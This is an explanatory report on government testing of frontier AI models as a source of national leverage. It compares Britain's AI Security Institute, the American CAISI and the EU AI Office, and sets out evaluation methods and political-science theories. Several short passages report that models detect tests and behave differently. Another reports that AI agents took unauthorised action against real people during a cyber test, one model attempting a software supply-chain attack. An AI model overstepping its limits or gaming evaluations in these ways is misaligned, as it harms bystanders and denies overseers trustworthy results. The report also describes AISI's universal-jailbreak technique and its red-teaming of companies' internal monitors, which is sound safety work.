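# Government testing of frontier AI as a source of power between states

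## What government AI testing is and how it could give a state influence

In government testing of frontier AI, state bodies examine frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This testing often happens before the companies that build the models, called frontier developers, release them. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models.

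Britain set up the first state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Other governments set up similar bodies, and in November 2024 institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a common forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

Some people see government AI testing as a source of national power. The commentator tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that founding AISI early gave Britain "international leverage". His evidence is that AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, for safety testing. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary used a different sort of power, export control law, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign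 nationals' access to two of its models. The order was partly a response to a dispute over a security flaw. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* records that the company cut off every customer to comply.

Leverage here means the influence a state has over what a developer or another state does because it is good at testing. This is hard to separate from other sources of influence, since a state with good testers may also have laws, companies or a market that would have given it the same influence anyway.

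### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and the filters that block them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that evaluations aim to improve understanding of a model and are not pass/fail tests or conditions for release.

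Testers do most of their work before they receive the model. In the procedure that the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers start with a risk model, which traces a path from a capability to a harm, such as from skill at writing code to an attack on a power grid. They choose tasks that represent steps on that path. Then they write down the method, the scoring rules and the format of the results, and senior researchers review all this before the model arrives. AISI calls this preregistration. It saves time later, when a release date may be days away.

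Testers need more than the public version of a model, because its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful-only" version (one without the usual refusals), a way to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also asks to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results. Any such access that a developer gives a tester before releasing the model is called pre-deployment access.

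The tests themselves differ a great deal in cost:

- Question sets are the cheapest. A second AI model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote, after the testers have compared its marks with those of human experts.
- Agent tests give the model software tools and a job with many steps. AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system, so that a program can check whether it succeeded.
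- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get dangerous help out of it.
- Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. They are slow, and nobody can run them for every risk.

A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers failed to bring the ability out. Testers therefore try different prompts, add software around the model and raise the limit on how much computing it may use on each task. The AI Security Institute found that raising this limit changes both measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Testers tune the model on one set of tasks and score it on another, then compare the scores with those of humans or earlier models. They report the results to the developer, ideally while there is still time to make changes.

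### Strict tests and weak ones

Two institutes can both say they have tested a model and mean very different things. Rigour is how well a test can find what matters, and five measures help to judge it: time, depth of access, independence, publication and consequences.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that its lightest tier of testing, which is fully automated, takes a few days to run and one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A standard tier with some manual work takes one to two weeks for the tests alone, and the deepest tier, with full expert red-teaming, takes several weeks. In practice, evaluators have had less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's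 estimate, that is too short for even the lightest tier once checking and reporting are included.

Charnock and colleagues also divide depth of access into three levels. At the first, testers send queries and read outputs, with minimal information about the model. At the second, they see some of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and get substantial information. At the third, they get full access to its internals, the ability to fine-tune it and comprehensive information. Shallow access mainly raises the risk of a false negative, in which testers miss a dangerous capability. With deeper access, testers could leak trade secrets or details of how to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that secure technical arrangements and practices from other industries can probably limit this risk.

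Independence depends on who chooses the tasks, who funds the testing, and whether testers could report bad results and still get access to the next model. Publication is hard to score. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research private, while *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits it with more transparency than any other voluntary regime. Both can be true, because voluntary testing regimes usually disclose little. Consequences are what must happen after a bad result. A bad result from AISI has no required consequences, since DSIT's founding paper leaves every release decision with the company.

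A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. In the weak test, a contractor paid by the developer gets the public version for four days, runs questions the developer chose, and sends a private memo, with the launch date already fixed. In the strict test, a publicly funded institute gets six weeks with a version that doesn't refuse requests, sets its own tasks, has amateurs try them with and without the model, and publishes its method and findings. The developer has agreed beforehand to hold the model back if the amateurs do much better with it. Both testers might report that they "found no serious risk", but only the institute's report would give a hospital much reassurance.

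Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens even a strict test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites accuracy of up to 80% in detecting tests. More time or access does not simply remove this problem.

### What a state must have

Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, test software, specialist knowledge and model access that a state needs to run its own evaluations. Governments have an advantage over private testers in specialist knowledge, because judging whether a model helps with weapons requires secrets that only governments hold.

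Building the software for government AI testing is a large job. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes five layers: a framework for writing and scoring tests, sealed environments where a model can run untrusted code, a controlled connection to the developers' systems, a working platform for researchers, and supercomputer capacity for the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AISI gives much of this away, including its test framework, Inspect, so a newcomer doesn't have to build it all.

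Money can buy staff, computing and software, and in time knowledge, but a state can get access to a model that isn't open-weight only if the developer consents or a law compels it. Rankings of national capacity can easily leave out access. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, uses six indicators of a state's capacity for safety research and risk assessment, including a national institution, dedicated funding, published methods and joint evaluations. None of the six measures whether the state's testers can get a model before its release.

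The three institutes that matter most for the question of leverage are built quite differently.

| Institute | Founded | Parent body | Power over developers | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; access by agreement | Over 100 technical staff; £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned to 2029/30; a further £120m announced in October 2026 |
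| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Announced November 2023; present name since June 2025 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | None to compel access; pre-release testing is voluntary | $10m to $15m, depending on the source; $28m requested for fiscal 2027 |
| AI Office, EU | 2024 | European Commission | Can demand information and evaluate models under the EU AI Act | Commission staff and budget |

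The British staff figure comes from DSIT's annual report, the yearly budgets from DSIT's research spending plans, and the extra £120 million from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. For CAISI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gives $10 million, NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) gives $11 million, and the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million, which it considers far too little for CAISI's tasks. Britain's planned £60 million is roughly five to eight times what the United States spends on its institute, depending on the figure used. If spending on testers alone produced leverage, Britain would have far more than the United States.

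The Network's other founding members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* says Germany, Brazil, Israel and China also have their own institutes.

### Testers, developers and markets

A state's means of pressure depend on its role. A state that hosts the testers gains information from them. One that hosts the developers can use courts, export controls and police powers that reach the company's own offices. One with a large market that developers do not want to lose can make sales conditional on obedience.

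Britain's potential influence comes mainly from its testers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and the British market is too small for the threat of losing it to put much pressure on a frontier developer. AISI relies on agreements with the companies. By October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

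The United States has a testing body, CAISI, as well as a very large market and jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This makes the effect of testing hard to isolate there, since a company that cooperates with CAISI may be thinking of the Commerce Department, which oversees it, or of government contracts. The EU has a large market and the legal power to evaluate models under its AI Act, but the leading developers are elsewhere. That power may even make access harder to get, since according to RUSI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator. China also has its own developers and a huge market.

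### Does expertise add anything to market size?

Political scientists had this argument about banks and personal data long before AI. The older view was that states with large markets set the rules, since foreign firms will accept almost anything to keep selling there. Bach and Newman (2005) argued in the working paper *Even Giants Need a Club* that a large market gives a state only potential power, which a regulator has to activate. They published a revised version of this argument as Bach and Newman (2007).

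Their reasoning starts from the foreign government that must decide whether to give in. It changes its rules when resistance would cost more than adjustment. The size of the market fixes how much its firms could lose, but a large possible loss is no threat if the regulator would never notice the breach or could not punish it. Put as a formula, which Bach and Newman leave in words, the foreign government gives in when

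$$p \times L > A$$

where $L$ is the loss from fines or exclusion, $p$ the chance of discovery and punishment, and $A$ the cost of adjusting. Market size drives $L$. What drives $p$ is regulatory capacity, the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules. It has three parts: expertise, coherence (one agency in charge, without rivals at home) and legal authority to impose sanctions. The authors multiply the parts. A regulator with scores of 9, 9 and 1 gets 81 and loses to one with 5, 5 and 5, which gets 125. With a zero anywhere, capacity is zero.

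Bach and Newman's best evidence that market size alone does not decide regulatory influence comes from securities markets. Between 1983 and 1991 the American market went from almost five times the size of the main European markets to less than twice their size, yet American regulators successfully spread their rules abroad during those years. From the late 1990s the ratio barely moved, but European influence grew. Bach and Newman also found that the United States long dominated international rules for pharmaceuticals while the EU shaped those for cosmetics, which is hard to explain by the overall size of the two economies alone.

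Taken literally, the multiplication gives AISI a score of zero, because the institute has expertise and a clear mandate but no sanctions. That score may be too low, since Bach and Newman count public condemnation as a penalty. An institute could therefore impose a small sanction by publishing a damning result about a named model, but it would give up that sanction if it kept the result private.

The theory also has limits that matter for AI. It covers states with large markets, and its cases set American regulators against European ones, so it offers no example of a medium-sized country with outstanding experts. It deliberately excludes cases where others adopt a rule for convenience and no interests conflict. The main outcome it studies is a change in another state's regulation, whereas AISI mostly tries to change what companies do. Young adds in *The European Union as a Global Regulator*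 that the EU's regulatory influence varies systematically, so even a capable regulator with a vast market should not expect the same success everywhere.

### Control of the chokepoint

A second theory concerns networks rather than markets. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that global networks tend to become lopsided. New users join the network that already has the most users, and a few central hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Hubs are very often on American territory. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others its use (the "chokepoint effect").

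A government needs authority over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it use the position. The United States and its allies could use financial messaging both to collect information and to cut other states off. The United States could also collect information through the internet, but it lacked institutions that would let it cut other states off.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic closely fits the chokepoint effect, because a few companies supply a service that the world wants and the state where they are based stops the supply. Pre-deployment access looks more like a small panopticon, because the tester learns what a model can do before almost anyone else. But the states Farrell and Newman describe can force the hub to hand over information, while AISI has to ask for access, and a developer or its government can end the arrangement.

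The strength of the comparison depends on how hard frontier models are to replace. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary goods that many suppliers offer and that need no network infrastructure. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only if the capability gap stays large enough to make access to American models valuable. Testing by the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

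### Telling the causes apart

Because capacity, jurisdiction and market size so often occur together, the most useful evidence comes from places that have some of them but not others, or from periods when only one of them changes.

Influence over developers is the most direct kind. If it comes from skill at testing, a company would fix a safeguard or delay a release because the testers found something its own staff had missed. It would also keep giving access to a skilled institute that could not compel it, and that access would get worse if the institute lost its best people. If the influence comes from jurisdiction or market size, companies would obey orders whether or not good evidence supported them, give most to the states that could hurt them most, and drop a foreign tester once their own government objected. The AI Security Institute attributes its continued access to the quality of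 its evaluations, which it calls "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". That may well be right, but it is the institute's account of its own success, and a company might also cooperate to stay on good terms with a friendly government or to delay regulation.

Influence over other governments should show in whom they turn to and what they do afterwards. In April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the British technology secretary said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its evaluation of Mythos. The OECD describes AISI as the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan and elsewhere. This fits the idea that expertise attracts followers, but it is weak evidence of leverage, since a government can copy an institute without changing any policy in response to its findings. After the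 June order cut off access, European leaders met Donald Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order and the meeting settled nothing. RUSI describes the real conversation as one between the White House and the company, as one would expect if control over the developers matters most.

Influence over standards is the slowest to appear. If it came from skill, an institute's methods would spread without legal pressure, including to states with larger markets, and official standards would include content traceable to its research. If it came from market power, developers would adopt whatever the EU or the United States required for sales, and testers elsewhere would follow. Inspect is the obvious candidate for influence through skill, since other governments use it, as do the private evaluators Apollo Research and METR. But this is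 close to the convenient, conflict-free adoption that Bach and Newman set aside, and a government can run Inspect while choosing its own tasks and its own threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

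## The United Kingdom: access by agreement and expertise

If skill at testing alone gives a state leverage, that leverage should be visible in Britain, which has few other ways to put pressure on developers. Since early 2024, AISI has tested frontier models before release, including models from American companies that had no legal duty to allow it.

### From task force to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million and a team of researchers inside government. Its jobs were to study the safety of advanced AI, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen British AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into AISI and kept Ian Hogarth as chair. According to DSIT, the research team became the core of the new institute, while the work on public services and British capabilities stayed with the department.

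That same month Britain hosted the first major AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Governments there agreed that both developers and states had a part in testing. They also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair it, and AISI would provide the secretariat. The interim version came out in May 2024. The secretariat role gave AISI some influence over the evidence other governments read, and did not require any company's permission.

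DSIT gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI. AISI was to run evaluations, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its early evaluations would test for help with weapons or cybercrime, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weaknesses in safeguards, and abilities that could let a model escape human control. DSIT also wrote that AISI was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

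On 14 February 2025 the Safety Institute became the Security Institute, a change that the government presented as a turn towards national security and crime. Its mission hardly changed. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a 2025 procurement notice issued under the new name, still uses the "minimise surprise" wording. The institute's publication list shows more work on crime after the change, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. But it also includes studies of how chatbots inform voters, how models flatter their users and how much AI speeds up office tasks, none of which is security work in a narrow sense. Bias, which was on the 2023 list, does not appear in the titles. The new name probably reflects how ministers wanted to present AISI more than a change in its daily work.

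### Staff, money and computing power

AISI has grown quickly. It had taken on 23 new researchers by February 2024. That May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 and announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the developers. The team has since grown to more than 100. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI built this team while paying less than the private sector.

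In 2023 the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI still needed it. It also promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power that includes Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which launched in July 2025. This computing power helps AISI run open-weight models, but it doesn't help AISI get access to closed ones.

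AISI can also lose its specialists. Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist in 2024. In October 2026 he gave evidence to MPs as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). If developers cooperate because of the quality of AISI's people, departures like this should eventually reduce its access. No public evidence suggests that Irving's departure has done so, but one departure from a team of over 100 is a weak test.

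### Promises and memoranda

In 2023 Sunak announced that the leading AI companies had pledged "priority access" to their systems for the Taskforce. When AISI replaced the Taskforce a few months later, DSIT said only that it would "seek" the same access for the new institute. The department also hoped that companies would lend staff and act where governments identified risks.

AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. But later that year, according to Computer Weekly, the House of Commons science committee was worried by press reports that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, although they had voluntarily agreed to at Bletchley. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, also warned that the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

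Since then AISI has replaced the general pledges with arrangements between named parties. The AI Security Institute announced the main ones as follows.

| Date | Partner | What the announcement covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Joint tests of advanced models, shared research findings, shared access to models, transfers of expert staff |
| September 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Continuing voluntary work on the security of their models |
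| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | A memorandum on research, which expands an existing partnership |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | Work on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and helping society withstand misuse |

DSIT calls these arrangements "access agreements with the major frontier developers". The word "access" may suggest more than the announcements, which describe joint work. A memorandum on research could be very useful to AISI without entitling it to see the next model by a certain date. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published in November, lists three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The third gap is the most serious for AISI's leverage, because AISI would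 need leverage when it disagrees with a company.

The agreement with the United States is the only one of the four between two governments. Its clause on sharing access matters a great deal to Britain because the United States has jurisdiction over most of the developers. The two institutes used the agreement within the year, jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, both before release. By July 2026 both countries had changed governments and both institutes had changed names, but the institutes were still working together, and that month they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

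That is a decent record for a memorandum. But the agreement is between two testing institutes, and it did not stop the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI. The request interrupted access for 17 days.

### What each side gets

A company that gives AISI access takes on some risk, because outsiders handle an unreleased product and may find something embarrassing just before launch. The company must therefore get something worthwhile in return.

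One benefit for developers is that AISI can draw on the defence and intelligence services' secret knowledge about weapons. Without this help, a developer may overestimate the danger and block harmless science, or miss a dangerous answer from its model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also good at defeating AI safeguards. In February 2026 it published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request). The technique works on the best-defended systems. Companies would much rather hear of such an attack from AISI than from criminals. By July 2026, some frontier companies were also letting AISI staff attack the internal monitors that the companies use to watch their own AI systems. A company would be unlikely to give that access to testers it considered mediocre.

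A less obvious attraction is that AISI can talk to all the rival developers. Competition law and trade secrets limit what these companies may tell each other, and DSIT suggested that AISI could act as a trusted go-between. A tester that has seen several companies' safeguards can tell each what tends to fail without revealing where it learned this.

The UK also benefits from AISI's credibility. Developers publish AISI's findings in the safety documents that accompany their models, where a government's judgement carries more weight than the company's own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI belongs to neither AI superpower, which makes it a plausible honest broker. An incident in 2026 showed how this credibility could suffer. During a routine cyber test, AI agents under AISI's supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident,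 changed its security arrangements and in October published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack on a software supply chain. Its openness probably limited the damage, but repeated incidents of this kind would undermine the trust AISI relies on.

Britain's main gain from testing is time to prepare. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible for AI, told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry in July that AISI shares what it learns with the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect critical infrastructure. This is useful even if no developer changes a model in response, because a state that learns in April what attackers will be able to do in June can start securing its hospitals straight away. But AISI could get this information without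 any leverage.

AISI's knowledge also has influence at home. On 30 November 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to MPs from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. It warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the same exchange, Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, noted that Burnham planned to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If he does, AISI's findings may reach other governments through British diplomacy, whatever the developers decide.

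### What the developers have done

The British government says that AISI's tests lead companies to change their models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "tangible changes" before deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of vulnerabilities in the dozens. By late 2025 AISI had tested over 30 models.

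For a long time the government would not say whose unreleased models AISI had seen. When an MP asked in January 2026 about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary. In March Narayan gave the same answer about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

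Narayan gave the fullest statement in the July hearing before the Business and Trade Committee, after Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, had assumed that AISI was not testing any of the new models because it had no power to demand them. Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could evaluate closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He said AISI had evaluated all of those companies' recent core models, though he could not say the same of the earliest ones. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had got such access through legislation. Britain had got it, in his words, by using "state capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification".

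Narayan strengthened his case by saying that none of the three companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". This slightly understates Britain's position, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are stronger examples. He did not list Meta or xAI, which the MP had also asked about in January, so the claim that capability secures access holds for three developers and is unproven for those two.

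Maynard then asked how good the access was. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim and came from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Their claims are partly compatible, because AISI can evaluate a model's abilities properly and still be unable to confirm that the safeguards it tested are the ones customers will get.

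The fixes show that AISI has some influence, since some models were released with fewer vulnerabilities than they would otherwise have had. But a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were, or whether the company's own staff would have found them a week later. The companies had also asked for the tests, so they presumably wanted to know about the vulnerabilities, and fixing one is usually much cheaper than delaying a launch. Stronger evidence of leverage would be a company that wanted to release a model but waited because AISI said it should. The official accounts of AISI's successes describe fixes rather than delayed releases, and Narayan accepted in July that Britain could not stop a release.

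The change over time is better evidence for the British view. In 2024 MPs were concerned about developers that reportedly withheld their models. By mid-2026 three of the most important developers were letting AISI test every major release. In between, Britain passed no law that could have forced them to, and its market did not suddenly grow, but AISI's technical staff more than tripled. Its growing skill probably explains part of the improvement. But models also became more dangerous, particularly in cyber security, which gave companies more reason to want a government's opinion before release and to fear regulation if they refused.

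Narayan sees testing as only one source of national influence. He described to the same committee a "ladder of strategic leverage" whose steps were to secure enough advanced chips, buy them from several suppliers, and build British technology in selected fields. He mentioned trust and safety as one of those fields, along with life sciences, cyber security and chip design.

### Can voluntary testing provide assurance?

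The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing cannot provide assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that a model is safe enough to use. However skilled the testers are, a reassuring result partly reflects the company's choices if the company decides which version they see, for how long, and what happens afterwards. Assurance also requires that the public can see the result. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

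One reply is that AISI never offered assurance. Its founding paper ruled out calling any system safe and warned that evaluations might miss a model's full abilities. This defends AISI well but ministers less well. In July, Maynard asked what comfort the government could give the country about risks that its own report had called potentially existential. Narayan answered that Britain gets "a first look at the models well before deployment". He added that comfort was no ground for complacency, but he was still offering voluntary tests as a reason to feel safer, which is the use the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to.

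The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies speak more freely to an adviser than to an inspector, and the reluctance RUSI found towards the EU's AI Office suggests that this is a real drawback. But the objection is to giving legal powers to AISI itself. The same paper supports a narrow law on frontier AI safety, and Parliament could give a right of access to another body that AISI advises.

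Narayan defended the method by its results, telling the committee that any change should be judged by whether it would still deliver access, though he did not rule out a statute at some point. This argument was persuasive in July, when the method was producing access, but less so in late September, when the White House made its request and AISI had no legal claim to fall back on. A British statute might not have helped much either, because the companies answer first to Washington. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* makes the same point about British use of frontier AI in general, which depends on commercial relationships that others can alter or withdraw.

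Events since 2024 have partly contradicted the critics. Companies have continued with voluntary testing, and AISI now sees more models and more of the systems around them. The legal position has barely changed. In its reply to the science committee's 2024 report, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, and it promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, even that footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary role. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI's access still depends on what Narayan, while defending it, called a "very tenuous ability".

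## The United States: testing by the state that hosts the developers

Like AISI, the American institute CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, but it belongs to a government that can also restrict the developers' exports, end their contracts and investigate them.

### From safety research to national security

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed memoranda that were not legally binding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) adds that the institute would have access before and after release, and that the two sides would research how to measure and reduce risks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With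 US Government on Safe AI Testing* reported that the institute planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart.

At the time, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required developers to do some testing and reporting. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes. The memoranda remained in effect, so the institute kept its access, but without the legal duties that had supported it.

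In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and partly changed its mandate. CAISI became the companies' main government contact for testing. The Commerce Department also told it to assess rival countries' AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American technology. This last task is very different from the safety research of 2024, and it gives CAISI an openly international purpose that AISI does not have.

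CAISI's losses are harder to identify. Its name no longer includes "safety", and the official language narrowed. The 2024 announcement was about safety research, while the May 2026 one was about "national security testing" and the state of international competition in AI. The tests may have changed less than the language, since testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useful for both safety and national security. Risks with no obvious link to national security, such as bias, have no clear place in the new mandate.

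CAISI then renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit what MeriTalk calls the Trump administration's priorities. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the new terms even though the government had just abolished their legal duty to report anything. They may have valued the testing, or they may have wanted to avoid a dispute with a new administration over a memorandum.

### What the 2026 agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes work that runs roughly as follows:

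1. The developer gives CAISI a model that the public cannot yet use.
2. It frequently supplies a version with reduced safeguards or none.
3. CAISI runs the evaluation, and evaluators from other agencies may join in. Experts from these agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.
4. If the test involves secrets, such as knowledge about weapons, the agreement allows the testers to work in a classified environment.
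5. CAISI shares information with the company, which can improve its product but does not have to.
6. CAISI can assess the model again after release.

By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is a respectable number for a small body, but it includes assessments after release as well as before, and NIST gives no breakdown. NIST also doesn't say in its announcement how long CAISI gets with a model, which models it has tested, or what happens if a company ignores a serious finding. It is therefore unclear whether the evaluations were thorough investigations or short runs of automated tests.

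Outsiders have since found CAISI harder to judge. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November it had not resumed publishing them.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

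Meanwhile, the White House has become more involved in managing CAISI. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, says that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

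Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that CAISI will have more influence, and perhaps more money, if it works close to the president. Both predictions could come true. Other governments have more reason to worry about political editing, because they cannot check a finding that CAISI keeps private and would have to trust that nobody in the White House had changed it.

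### Executive Order 14409

The White House's formal role in testing comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back form of the 21 May version. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, so the delay may have changed little.

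*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

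The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although some press accounts describe them as a review before public release. Trusted partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could see it much more than a month before ordinary customers do.

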